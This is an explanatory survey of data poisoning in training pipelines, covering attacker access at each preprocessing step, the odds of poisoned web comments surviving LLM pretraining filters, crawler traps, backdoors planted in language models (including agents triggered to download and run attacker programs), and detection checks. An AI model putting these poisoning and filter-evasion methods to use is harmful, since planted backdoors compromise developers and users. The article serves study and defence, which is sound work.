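# Data poisoning through cleaning, preprocessing and ordering: how training pipelines are attacked and how tampering is detected

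## Mapping the pipeline and what an attacker can reach

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model before or during its training. The attacker manipulates the training data, or the way software transforms or presents the data, so that the finished model misbehaves. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), dates the first known example to 2006, when an attack worked against a program that generated signatures for recognising computer worms. An attack on spam filters followed in 2008, and researchers have since poisoned image classifiers, malware detectors and language models.

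Models rarely learn from raw data. A training pipeline, the sequence of steps from data collection to the finished model, discards some of the data, fills gaps in the rest, rescales values, makes altered copies and puts everything in an order. The steps between collection and the model are usually called preprocessing. An attacker can exploit each step either by supplying data that the step will turn into poison even when it works as intended, or by tampering with the step itself.

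### One dataset, step by step

Suppose a company wants a model that recognises road signs. Drivers upload 1,000 photographs. Each comes with the phone's estimate of the distance to the sign in metres and a label ("stop", "give way", "speed limit"), which is the answer the model should learn to give. A photograph, its distance and its label together make one example.

**Filtering** removes examples. A script drops duplicates, unreadable files and photographs with an implausible distance, say 40 in all, leaving 960. Some of its rules are fixed in advance, such as a minimum file size. Others depend on the data, such as "drop any distance more than three standard deviations from the mean". Applying such a rule is a fitted step, which means a preprocessing step whose settings the software computes from the data it processes. Fitted steps matter for security because every example helps set the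 rule for all the others. If nine distances are 10 metres, someone who supplies a tenth of 110 metres raises the mean from 10 to 20.

**Repair** fills gaps and corrects errors. Some phones sent no distance, so the script inserts the median of the distances it has, which makes this a fitted step too.

**Rescaling** puts values on a common range. For the distances, the script replaces each value $x$ with $(x-\mu)/\sigma$, where $\mu$ is the mean and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. For photographs, rescaling means resizing. The model here is a neural network, which usually accepts pictures of only one size. VGG19, an example from Quiring and Rieck's *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks* (2020), takes pictures of 224 by 224 pixels. Most photographs are larger and must be shrunk.

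**Augmentation** produces altered copies of images, for instance by rotating or blurring them, so that the model learns that a tilted stop sign is still a stop sign. *Augmentation Backdoors* (Rance, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) counts any randomly applied transformation that preserves the class of the image as augmentation. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical pipeline in which augmentation runs during training, on one batch of images at a time. The altered copies may therefore never be saved to disk, where someone could inspect them.

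**Shuffling** puts the examples in random order. The data loader, the software that reads examples from storage and passes them to the training code, then splits the sequence into batches. The model is updated once per batch. With 32 examples per batch, the 960 photographs make 30 batches. One pass through all of them is an epoch, and training usually takes many epochs.

**Stochastic gradient descent (SGD)** is the standard training method. The model contains a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters $\theta$. For each batch the training code computes the loss $\hat{L}$, which measures how far the model's answers are from the labels, and then the gradient $\nabla\hat{L}$, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. It moves the parameters a small step the other way:

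$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \eta\,\nabla \hat{L}_k(\theta_k)$$

Here $k$ counts the batches and $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. The road-sign model gets 30 such updates per epoch. Each gradient is computed from 32 photographs, so it only estimates the gradient for all 960. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021) point out in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* that the estimate is right on average if every batch is equally likely to come up, but that practitioners rarely test or enforce that randomness.

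A large language model goes through the data pipeline more than once. *Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development* (He, Xing and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes pre-training on web-scale text, instruction tuning on examples of instructions and answers, and preference learning on human judgements. The data come from different places at each stage, so an audit needs a separate map for each.

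### Three kinds of access

*The outsider* only supplies data. None of the code is malicious, and the attacker has no account on any of the company's machines. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, study a very weak attacker of this kind, who posts comments on public web pages hoping they end up in a language model's training text. This attacker does not know which pages a crawler will visit and cannot see the training code or data. Site owners control whether a comment can appear, crawler operators control what text gets captured, and model developers control what survives filtering. However, the attacker can run publicly released filtering tools on their own computer and rewrite the comment until it passes.

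In the road-sign example, a driver could upload a photograph that shows a stop sign at full size but a speed-limit sign after the pipeline shrinks it. Quiring and Rieck combine this trick with poisoning. It requires knowing the scaling algorithm and the model's input size, so they first consider an insider who can change the data but not the training process. An outsider would have to guess the algorithm and input size, which is easier if the company uses a standard model and a library's default settings.

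He and colleagues argue that researchers too often assume, without justification, that an outside attacker can access the training data, even though developers guard and clean it heavily. This criticism is fair for much of the literature, but it applies least to data that a company deliberately accepts from strangers.

*The supplier or insider* alters the code of a step. For example, the company might install a free augmentation library that, alongside its normal work, occasionally turns a photograph 45 degrees clockwise and changes its label to "speed limit". The model then learns that any sign at that angle is a speed limit. Rance and colleagues built similar attacks, in which the attacker needs access only to the individual examples that pass through the library, not to the model. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020) describes an attacker who knows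 still less and tampers with the code that computes the loss. This attacker knows the task, the general type of data and the likely model designs, but not the training data, the training run or the resulting model. This limits the attack less than it might seem, because the code handles the real photographs, labels and model once it runs inside the company.

*Whoever controls storage or data loading* decides what the model sees and when. Without altering any photographs or labels, they could deliver all the stop signs at the start of each epoch and all the speed limits at the end, so that the last updates all push the model towards "speed limit". Shumailov and colleagues list where the code for an ordering attack could sit: the operating system that handles file requests, the disk, the software that draws the random sample, the manager of distributed storage, or the part of the pipeline that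 fetches data ahead of time. Different organisations may own these components.

These are kinds of access, and one employee may have all of them. In *Let the Neurons Die* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), an insider at the preprocessing stage reorders the examples.

The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues lists six capabilities that an attacker of a predictive model might have. "Training data control" fits the outsider and "source code control" fits the supplier. The other four are control of the model, control of the test data, a limit on control over labels, and the ability to send queries. None is specific to storage or to the order of the data. A tampered random number generator would fall under source code control, where the taxonomy mentions it. A compromised disk has no obvious place in the list, even though the same document elsewhere recommends considering storage systems as part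 of the attack surface. An auditor who works only from the six capabilities could overlook the data loader.

Mathematical guarantees can have the same gap. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) assumes that each poisoned example keeps the original's place in its batch, so its guarantee does not cover an attacker who reorders the data.

### What the attacker wants and knows

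A **backdoor** is behaviour chosen by the attacker that appears only when the input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov express this as two tasks in one model $\theta^*$. The model gives the correct answer on an ordinary input $x$, so $\theta^*(x)=y$, and the attacker's answer on an input $x^*$ that contains the trigger, so $\theta^*(x^*)=y^*$. Because the model still performs the first task, its results on an ordinary accuracy test look normal. The trigger might be a sticker on a sign, or something that occurs anyway, such as a certain name in a film review. An attacker who uses a naturally occurring trigger doesn't need to control the data at test time, although Vassilev and colleagues write that backdoor attacks require control of both training and test data.

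A **targeted attack** changes the model's answer for a few inputs the attacker picked, such as images of the stop sign at one junction, without using a trigger. An **availability attack** slows training or makes the model worse in general, so that the road-sign model misreads all kinds of signs. Any of these attacks can be clean-label, meaning that the attacker doesn't change the labels and every label looks right.

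Papers disagree about what to call a general loss of accuracy. Shumailov and colleagues call it an "integrity" attack and keep "availability" for attacks that lengthen training, though they acknowledge that other definitions exist. Li and colleagues, who also study ordering, call it "availability", as do Vassilev and colleagues. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) treats "untargeted", "indiscriminate" and "availability" as synonyms and reserves "integrity" for targeted attacks and backdoors. Calling it "availability", as NIST does, is more common and the safer default, but anyone comparing two papers on ordering has to check which quantity each one measured.

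Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows. In a **white-box** attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the training data, model design and training settings. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* assumes the attacker also knows the parameter values at every training step and can therefore adapt the attack during training. In a **black-box** attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system, and gray-box attacks lie in between. An attacker who cannot see the victim's model often trains an approximation of it, called a surrogate model, and uses that to plan the attack.

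The term "black-box" can mislead because an attacker who knows little about the model or data may still have extensive access to the pipeline. The black-box attacker in Shumailov and colleagues' paper cannot see the model and starts with no knowledge of the data, but operates inside the data loader, sees every batch and chooses the next one. Shumailov and colleagues describe this threat model as one of the strongest in the literature.

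### Why the raw dataset can look clean

Looking through the photographs catches crude poison, such as a stop sign with a coloured square on it and the wrong label, but it can miss tampering by all three attackers.

The outsider's photograph looks like a stop sign at full size. The speed limit appears only after resizing, in a file that the pipeline may never save. Similarly, a distance in a table may be plausible by itself and do damage only by shifting a mean or a threshold. A malicious supplier may leave nothing to find in the folder. Rance and colleagues stress that their backdoor exists only after augmentation, whereas ordinary poison sits in the dataset, where anyone can detect it at any time. A poisoned loss function is even further from the data, and Esfandiari and colleagues state that their statistical test for poisoned datasets does not address attacks of that type. An attacker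 who controls loading can do harm through the order of the examples alone, which a folder of photographs does not record.

An inspector has to look at the output of each step, and finally at the data the model received, in the order it received it.

### Four questions for each step

An auditor can ask the same four questions about each step of the pipeline. Who controls the step, including the libraries and machines it runs on? What does it compute from the data, and so how could one bad example affect the rest? What record does it leave? What check would expose tampering? For the road-sign model, the answers might look like this.

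| Step | Who controls it | What it computes from the data | Record to keep | Check that would expose tampering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Drivers; the company's upload server | Nothing | Source, date and hash of each file | Compare stored files with their original hashes |
| Filtering | Author of the script | Mean and standard deviation for the cut-off | The cut-off; lists of kept and dropped examples | Rerun the filter; see how far a few examples move the cut-off |
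| Repair | Author of the script | Median distance | Which values it filled, and with what | Recompute the median on examples from a trusted source |
| Rescaling | Library supplier | Mean and standard deviation of the distances; new pixels for each photograph | Library version, scaling algorithm, settings | View photographs at the size the model receives |
| Augmentation | Library supplier | Altered copies, with random settings | Code version, random seed, a sample of outputs | Read the code; compare labels before and after |
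| Shuffling and loading | Owners of the disk, operating system and loader | Nothing, if honest | Random seed; sequence of example identifiers | Regenerate the order and compare it with what the model received |
| SGD updates | Author of the training code; owner of the machines | Losses and gradients | Training transcript | Repeat a stretch of training and compare the result |

A hash, or cryptographic hash, is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if any part of the file changes. A random seed is the starting number from which software generates its "random" choices, so the same seed and code should reproduce the same shuffle. A training transcript logs the data sequence, the settings and the model's intermediate states so that someone else can repeat parts of the run. Together, these records make up the data's provenance, which is the history of where the data came from and what happened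 to it.

A matching record does not prove that data or code is free of tampering. Some publishers release a dataset as a list of web addresses, and an attacker can buy a lapsed domain on the list and put new content there. Vassilev and colleagues recommend that the publisher also release hashes for the downloader to verify, which works against this attack. But a hash can't detect the driver's trick photograph, because the photograph was already poisoned when the company computed its hash. Similarly, a recorded version number confirms that the company ran the library version it meant to run, but the number will still match if the supplier had tampered with that version.

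## Filtering web text: how much poison survives

Developers of large language models take most of their pre-training text from the web, then filter out most of what they collect. They discard pages that are unreadable, repetitive, badly written or in the wrong language. Developers built these filters to improve their models, not to stop attackers, but the filters also remove a good deal of poison. Some developers publish their filtering code, so outsiders can measure how much poison it removes.

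### From web page to training text

Pipelines usually start with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Its crawler follows links and saves the pages it finds, producing a new collection roughly every month. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report for an open language model, describes a current pipeline in detail.

The pipeline first extracts each page's text by stripping out code and layout and keeping what looks like the main text. Rule-based filters then drop pages from blocklisted addresses, pages that are very short or very long, and pages with too many symbols, too few letters, heavy repetition or common spam phrases. A small classifier identifies the language of the pages, and the pipeline keeps only those in English.

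Deduplication removes exact copies, then near-copies, then long passages that recur across pages. From each group of near-copies, the pipeline keeps the page with the latest crawl date. If an attacker adds a poisoned comment to an old page and the crawler visits again, the poisoned version may therefore replace the clean one.

Finally, a classifier gives each page a quality score. Its developers trained it to distinguish collections of instructions, explanations and chatbot conversations from ordinary web text, so a high score means that a page resembles those collections. The pipeline sorts pages into 24 topics and divides each topic into 20 tiers by score. This step is fitted, because a page's tier depends on the other pages. The developers drop the lowest tiers and repeat the highest-scoring pages up to seven times, so a poisoned page that scores well could appear in the training data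 several times.

| Step in *Olmo 3* | What it examines | Web documents left |
|---|---|---|
| Text extraction | Page code and layout | 252.6 billion |
| Rules and language filter | Address, length, symbols, repetition, language | 38.8 billion |
| Exact deduplication | Hash of the text | 12.8 billion |
| Near-copy deduplication | Overlap between pages | 9.8 billion |
| Repeated passages | Strings of 500 bytes or more | 9.7 billion |
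| Selection by topic and quality | Classifier scores | 3.15 billion |

About one document in eighty survives every step. Other pipelines use similar steps in a different order. *CuraWeb* (2026) removes exact copies early, which cuts 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion, and then applies a blocklist of addresses, which leaves 39.1 billion. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) adds language models that score each document on several qualities, including factual accuracy, which no step in the table checks.

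Developers may also have reason to filter less, which would let more poison through. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) compared an unfiltered pool of web text with filtered versions, three of which kept 28.2%, 45.3% and 13% of the data. Models trained on the unfiltered pool eventually outperformed those trained on any of the filtered versions.

Some pipelines end by having a language model rephrase existing web pages, because good web text is running short (*BeyondWeb*, 2025). *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) used this method to build a dataset of 486 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes about 6.5 trillion tokens of rephrased web text, some of it turned into questions and answers.

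### The odds for a poisoned comment

An attacker who posts comments on public pages has to get past all of this. Graf and colleagues estimate the chance of success with a method they call HALFLIFE, which multiplies three probabilities:

$$P(\text{include}) = P(\text{injectable}) \times P(\text{captured} \mid \text{injectable}) \times P(\text{not filtered} \mid \text{captured, injectable})$$

For the first factor, they scanned 181,857 pages from a late-2025 Common Crawl collection and found comment sections on 3.4%. For the second, they worked on saved copies, to avoid harming real sites. They replaced existing comments with poisoned question-and-answer pairs averaging 37.5 words and ran the same extraction software as *Olmo 3*. The poison was still there in 71.9% of cases. The third factor comes from the filters of the same pipeline. Of the pages with extracted poison, 28.8% passed the rules,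 40.4% of those passed the English-language filters, and 47.1% of the remainder passed the quality classifier, or 5.5% in all. Deduplication made no difference. The result is

$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

or about 0.13%. The paper's introduction gives 0.15%, but the stages it reports multiply out to 0.13%.

An attacker who wants $n$ poisoned documents in the corpus must try $n/p$ pages, where $p$ is this probability. Graf and colleagues aim for 250 documents because Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that number was enough for a simple backdoor. Reaching 250 takes about 190,000 pages if $p$ is 0.13%, and about 167,000 if $p$ is 0.15%.

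Most of those 190,000 pages have no comment section, so the attacker would post only about 6,300 comments, which is 250 divided by the last two factors. But the 3.4% includes sites where commenting requires an account. In a separate sample of 372,883 pages with comments, Graf and colleagues found that 84,429, or 23%, accepted comments without one. If that share holds generally, an attacker who never registers would have to go through more than 800,000 pages to find enough open forms. The estimate also leaves out moderation and spam protection on the site's server, which can't be seen in saved pages. Graf and colleagues tested posting only on their own installations of WordPress, the most common comment platform, with default settings. The true yield is therefore probably lower than 0.13%, though automated commenting could still reach these volumes.

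They point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl is more than all of Wikipedia, which makes up 0.067% of the documents in the *Olmo 3* corpus. The comparison makes the attack look larger than it is, because an attacker would have to attempt the attack on every page in a crawl to reach 0.13% of it.

The filters removed most of the poisoned pages for reasons other than the poison. They passed 5.5% of the poisoned pages and 7.2% of the same pages with their original comments, a difference that Graf and colleagues do not consider significant. The filters score whole pages, so a 37-word comment barely changes the result. In one test, a page with a comment claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia scored nearly 300 times the minimum for its topic.

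This also limits what an attacker gains from practising on public filtering tools. Graf and colleagues had GPT-4.1 revise comments over several rounds, with feedback on which ones had survived, but survival did not rise significantly. An attacker would probably gain more by choosing pages that already pass the filters than by revising the comment.

Poisoned advertisements fail at extraction, though they seem to offer an easier route because anyone can buy space on thousands of sites at once. Common Crawl saves a page's code without running it, and automatically placed advertisements appear only when a browser runs the code. Among more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 archived pages, Graf and colleagues found 92.9% empty and no text advertisements. When they loaded 10,000 pages in a full browser, most slots filled, but 75.9% held a separate embedded document whose text the crawler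 could not read as part of the page. Another 5.6% contained readable text, but none of it came from advertisers. Most was Google's own suggested topics, and the rest was stray program code.

Paraphrasing removes some kinds of poison but leaves others. Graf and colleagues inserted four kinds into documents that had passed every filter, then had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia. Random characters, meant to teach a model to produce gibberish, survived in 1.2% of documents, and text meant to make a model repeat its instructions survived in 1.0%. When the poison paired a trigger with a harmful answer, the answer's content survived in 70.0% of documents, but the trigger, which the backdoor needs to work, survived in only 6.7%. Claims that one company is better than another survived in 65.3%.

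If a developer trained only on rewritten text, an attacker would have to poison about 300,000 pages to get 250 claims into the training data, and about 16 million to get in 250 documents of gibberish. Few developers do this. The Arcee report describes a training mix of 20 trillion tokens, a little over 8 trillion of them synthetic, so poison could still enter through the original text.

### Poison Fountain and crawler traps

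Some website owners already feed bad data to crawlers on purpose. Poison Fountain, a service that appeared around the turn of 2026, generates faulty text and code for this. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, quotes its makers as wanting to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". The site's server forwards crawlers' requests to the service, which produces new output every time.

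In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected 2,000 of its responses and had three people check a sample of 322. They looked for calls to software functions that don't exist, misuse of real functions, false claims and broken logic. They found at least one such defect in 66.5% of the code samples and 69.6% of the text samples. One program had two branches swapped, so it saved nothing when there was something to save. A sports report mentioned the "Fort Worth Astros", a baseball team that doesn't exist.

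They then ran the output through public pipelines. The one for code comes from StarCoder2, a code-writing model, and removes near-copies, automatically generated files, markup and files with odd formatting. 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code passed, compared with 95.0% of unfiltered code from GitHub. Of the Poison Fountain samples that passed, 65.2% were defective, almost the same share as before filtering. This pipeline reads code repositories, not web pages, so somebody would first have to upload the code to one. Zhang and colleagues mention a tool that does this automatically.

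For text, they rebuilt the pipelines behind three public corpora, FineWeb, C4 and DCLM, and compared the poison with genuine material.

| Share that survives | DCLM | FineWeb | C4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 0.1% | 13.0% | 50.8% |
| Raw Common Crawl | 0.2% | 8.7% | 15.3% |
| Real technical documentation | 0.2% | 0.3% | 55.3% |

More of Poison Fountain's text than of the raw crawl survived the FineWeb and C4 filters, mainly because the poison is in English and only 28.1% of the raw crawl is. A fairer comparison is with the raw pages that passed the language filter, of which 33.2% survived FineWeb and 46.8% survived C4. FineWeb removed a larger share of the poison than of these pages, while C4 removed about the same share of each.

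Of the Poison Fountain samples that failed FineWeb's filters, 97.2% broke the same rule, which discards a page if too many of its "words" have no letters in them. Most of the service's text imitates technical documentation, full of numbers and symbols, and the rule removes genuine documentation even more often, so FineWeb's result isn't evidence that the pipeline detects errors. Neither is DCLM's low figure, since DCLM rejects nearly everything. When Zhang and colleagues applied DCLM's quality classifier by itself, 42.6% of Poison Fountain's text scored high enough to keep, compared with 11.2% of real English pages.

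Crawler traps show how much can depend on formatting. A trap serves crawlers endless linked pages, mainly to waste their time. Nepenthes, a well-known trap, fills its pages with text from a Markov generator, which picks each word based on which words tend to follow the preceding ones. The text looks normal for a few words at a time but is meaningless. The three pipelines each let through between 2.0% and 6.7% of these pages. Iocaine is a trap whose pages contain little besides titles and links. C4 let through 3.8% of them, and the other two pipelines removed them all.

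However, 69.1% of the pages from a blogger's trap survived FineWeb's filters. To find out why, Zhang and colleagues copied the trap's page format, filled it with their own Markov text and changed one feature at a time. Ending paragraphs with a full stop raised the share of pages that survived FineWeb from 16.4% to 91.9%, and the share that survived C4 from 7.4% to 49.2%. DCLM's classifier rejected every page with or without the full stop.

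Some of this output has reached web archives. Zhang and colleagues searched the Common Crawl collections from January to June 2026 for eight addresses that forum users had named as serving such pages. They found three, with 704 captures and 564 distinct documents. Nepenthes supplied 495 of the documents, the blogger's trap 55 and Poison Fountain 14. The tools' own developers ran all three sites, and an independent Poison Fountain site did not appear in the archive, so these figures are weak evidence of how well the tools work when ordinary site owners install them.

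A page in Common Crawl may still be filtered out before it reaches a training corpus. FineWeb's released dataset draws on crawls up to June 2025, before Poison Fountain existed. Zhang and colleagues searched two of those crawls, which together contained 36 archived Nepenthes pages, and found one of those pages in the dataset among more than 443 million documents. This roughly matches their finding that 3.0% of archived Nepenthes pages pass their copy of the FineWeb pipeline. They did not train a model on any of the tools' output. The page is evidence that nonsense can get into the dataset, but nobody would expect one such page in 443 million to harm a model.

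### Where the figure of 250 documents comes from

Souly and colleagues tested whether it is right to measure poison as a percentage of the training data, as earlier work usually did. Large models look safe by that measure because they train on so much text that even 0.1% of it is more than most attackers could supply.

They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They also trained versions of the two smallest models on half and double that amount. Each model's training data had 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents mixed in at random positions. They ran each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

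Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The model was meant to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. Souly and colleagues measured this with perplexity, which is high when text is hard for a language model to predict. They counted a rise of more than 50 after the trigger as success. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 at every model size.

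The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, yet the effect was similar. Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests that included a trigger. Here too, the number of poisoned examples needed hardly changed when they increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

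The result is strong evidence against relying on percentages, at least for simple backdoors and models of up to 13 billion parameters, but it does not establish 250 as a general threshold. The researchers chose gibberish because they could measure it without further training, and a more complicated behaviour may need more examples. They also put the documents straight into the training data, bypassing any filter that might have removed them, and rewriting destroys this kind of poison almost completely.

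The 250-document figure also transfers poorly to comments. A poisoned document in these experiments averaged 1,680 tokens, while a comment of 37.5 words has about 50. If the amount of poisoned text matters as well as the number of documents, an attacker would need about 8,400 comments to match the 420,000 tokens in 250 documents. Someone who controls whole pages, for example after buying a lapsed domain, would not have this problem. The 190,000 pages in the HALFLIFE calculation are therefore an estimate of the effort needed to place 250 comments, which may not be enough to create a backdoor.

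### What later training does to the poison

To reach users, poison in pre-training text has to outlast instruction tuning and the other later stages, which often use carefully selected data.

Graf and colleagues tested this with claims that favour one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters and measured how often each model gave a higher probability to a sentence praising the attacker's preferred company than to the same sentence with the names swapped. For the largest model, poison amounting to 0.1% of the tokens raised this rate from 52.5% to 71.5%. After clean instruction tuning, the poisoned model's rate was 2.6 percentage points above that of a clean model. The smallest model kept more of the effect, 7.4 of its original 18.6 points. When the poison had no question-and-answer labels, which makes it harder to spot, no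 measurable effect remained in the largest model.

Even the smallest dose in these experiments, 0.001% of the tokens, was large for someone posting comments. For the largest model, it comes to about 520,000 tokens, or some 10,000 comments of the length HALFLIFE assumes. At a success rate of 0.13%, the attacker would have to try about 8 million pages.

Souly and colleagues also found that later training weakens backdoors. In a separate experiment, they trained a model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger. Further training on clean text slowly weakened this behaviour, and fine-tuning on 2,000 examples that discouraged answering in German nearly eliminated it. Those examples directly opposed the planted behaviour, and a developer who didn't know about the backdoor could choose such examples only by luck.

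In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned the pre-training data of models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, then used only clean data to train the models into agents that run commands on a user's computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent issue a command to download and run a program of the attacker's choosing when a request contained a file path with a certain company's name in it. Given 32 attempts at each such request, the smallest model issued the command at least once for 13.1% of requests, the middle one for 51.9% and the largest for 92.7%. On ordinary requests, the poisoned models performed about as well as clean ones.

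The effect weakens as models grow in one study and strengthens in the other. The studies use different measures, and a single success in 32 attempts is easier to achieve than a shift in average preferences. The form of the poison probably matters too. Graf and colleagues used short questions and answers. Hu and colleagues got a 92.7% success rate with documents that stated the rule as a fact in ordinary prose, such as a note about a software update. When they instead used sample conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, the success rate for the largest model was 3.2%. They suggest that clean conversations overwrite a learned pattern of response but not a learned "fact". If so, the poison that lasts best is also the kind that looks most like normal text.

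The high success rates came from poison making up 0.1% of the tokens, or about half a million documents. Hu and colleagues tried smaller amounts only with a weaker trigger, a rare string of symbols. With 2,500 poisoned documents, the largest model issued the command for 1.4% of requests. That figure comes from a single training run, and a run with 20 times as much poison gave 0.8%, so it is too noisy to support a threshold. Hu and colleagues also added their documents to FineWeb after its filters had run, so whether half a million such documents could get through a pipeline remains untested.

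None of these studies traced a piece of poison from a public web page to harmful behaviour in a finished model. Zhang and colleagues showed that real output from a trap entered a corpus, and Hu and colleagues showed that poison already in a corpus can control an agent. The success rate of the whole attack is still unknown, and multiplying the separate results would give a misleading estimate because they involve different kinds of poison in very different amounts.

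### Checks that look beyond form

Rules, language filters and most quality classifiers check a text's length, symbols, repetition and resemblance to good writing, but not whether it is correct. Zhang and colleagues also tested three published poisoning attacks with known effects on models, and the pipelines kept the poisoned documents at rates within 6.4 percentage points of those for the clean originals.

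The obvious addition is a language model that checks for correctness, and the factual-accuracy scores in *JoyAI-LLM Flash* are a step in that direction, but the evidence so far is discouraging. Zhang and colleagues asked six language models to find defects in the 322 samples that people had checked. The models' agreement with the human labels, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is no better than chance, 1 is perfect), ranged from 0.16 to 0.57. The human annotators reached 0.92 among themselves on a similar measure. Three models got the overall defect rate nearly right but flagged the wrong documents, which is useless for filtering. Errors that required reading a whole document were the hardest to find. The six included GPT-5.4-mini and other models well below the current best, so a stronger model might do better, at a higher cost per page.

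Fine-tuning datasets are small enough to check every example, but the checks can still miss poison. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) hid 100 poisoned examples among 5,040 clean ones and applied several anomaly detectors and a language-model judge. Most configurations found none of the poisoned examples. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) tested defences that included a judge and paraphrasing, in some cases with full knowledge of the attack, and reports that poisoning can survive such defences.

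Simple automatic checks don't separate poisoned code from genuine code either. A program can verify that every function and library the code refers to exists, but Poison Fountain's code had fewer unresolved library references than genuine code (3.0% against 10.0%). Most of the poisoned code's defects are in its logic, and running it against tests could expose some of them. Zhang and colleagues recommend verifying how programs behave, but they did not measure how much poison this would catch.

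The better-supported checks concern where text came from. Graf and colleagues propose that extraction software separate comments from the main text and either drop them or filter them on their own. They did not test this, but it addresses the weakness they measured, which is that a short comment gets the score of the page around it. Dropping every comment would keep out poison placed in comments wherever the software recognises them correctly, but it would also remove genuine discussions. They also suggest comparing successive crawls of a page and flagging new comments, which would help where the pipeline keeps the latest of several near-copies.

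Blocking known sources is easy but incomplete. Forum users had disclosed all three sites that Zhang and colleagues traced into Common Crawl, so a developer could have blocked them. However, the researchers also found 4,353 documents from two sites run by Iocaine's developer, which no post in their data mentioned. These documents made up 88.5% of all the output they found in the archive. A blocklist based on the forums would have missed them, though the filters remove nearly all of Iocaine's pages.

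Searching a corpus for known bad text does not work against Poison Fountain. Every defect the annotators confirmed appeared only once in the 2,000 responses, and the phrases that recurred were harmless, such as licence notices. An auditor therefore needs each document's URL and capture time. Zhang and colleagues used these to trace the Nepenthes page in FineWeb to the Common Crawl capture it came from, with timestamps that matched to the second.

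## Cleaning tables: outliers, rescaling and missing values

Developers choose most of the rules for filtering web text in advance. Tables of numbers, such as loan applications, sensor readings or the distances in the road-sign example, more often go through fitted steps, whose settings are calculated from the data. Adding a few rows or deleting a few values can therefore change how the software treats all the other rows.

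### How one value squeezes the rest

Two kinds of rescaling are common. Min-max scaling turns the smallest value in a column into 0 and the largest into 1:

$$x' = \frac{x - x_{\min}}{x_{\max} - x_{\min}}$$

The other kind is standardisation, the rescaling from the road-sign example, which replaces each value with $z = (x-\mu)/\sigma$.

Suppose ten drivers report their distances from a sign as 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 50 metres. Min-max scaling spreads these evenly between 0 and 1. If an eleventh driver reports 5,000 metres, that becomes the maximum, and the ten genuine distances all fall between 0 and 0.009. Standardisation compresses them almost as much, from a range of −1.57 to 1.57 before the eleventh report to one of −0.33 to −0.30 after it. With either method, the model now receives nearly the same value for a sign 5 metres away as for one 50 metres away.

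The road-sign script's outlier filter, which removes values more than three standard deviations from the mean, would remove the 5,000, which has a $z$ of 3.16. But if two drivers report 5,000 metres, the two values raise the mean and standard deviation so much that each has a $z$ of only 2.24, and the filter keeps both. In general, if identical extreme values make up a share $p$ of a column, their $z$ cannot exceed $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, however extreme they are. Once they make up a tenth of the column, their $z$ cannot exceed 3, so the filter can never remove them.

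This example is an illustration. None of the studies discussed below attacked rescaling alone, but one chose its rescaling with an attacker in mind.

### Poisoned feature selection

Feature selection drops the columns of a table that seem to contribute little to the prediction. The selection is fitted to the data, so poisoned rows can change which columns are kept. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues tested this on a detector of malicious PDF files in *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?* (2015). Each row of their table described one file, and 114 columns counted how often certain keywords appeared in the file's internal structure.

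The attack targeted three methods for selecting columns: LASSO, ridge regression and the elastic net. All three fit a linear model with a penalty on large weights and rank the columns with the largest weights as the most useful. LASSO's penalty pushes many weights to exactly zero, so it keeps few columns. The attacker started with some extra files and repeatedly adjusted their keyword counts in the direction that increased the model's error.

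The clean training set had 300 files. Adding 75 poisoned files, a fifth of the enlarged set, raised LASSO's error from 2% to 20% and the other two methods' error by slightly less. Copying random files and flipping their labels did much less damage. The attacker didn't need the real training data, because an attack planned on a surrogate set of similar files worked about as well.

To measure the effect on the selection itself, Xiao and colleagues compared the top $k$ columns before and after the attack with an index:

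$$I = \frac{rd - k^2}{k(d-k)}$$

Here $d$ is the total number of columns and $r$ is the number that appear in both selections. Identical selections give 1, and selections that overlap only by chance give about 0. For the top 30 of 114 columns, about 8 would overlap by chance. With less than 5% poison, LASSO's selections were almost random by this measure.

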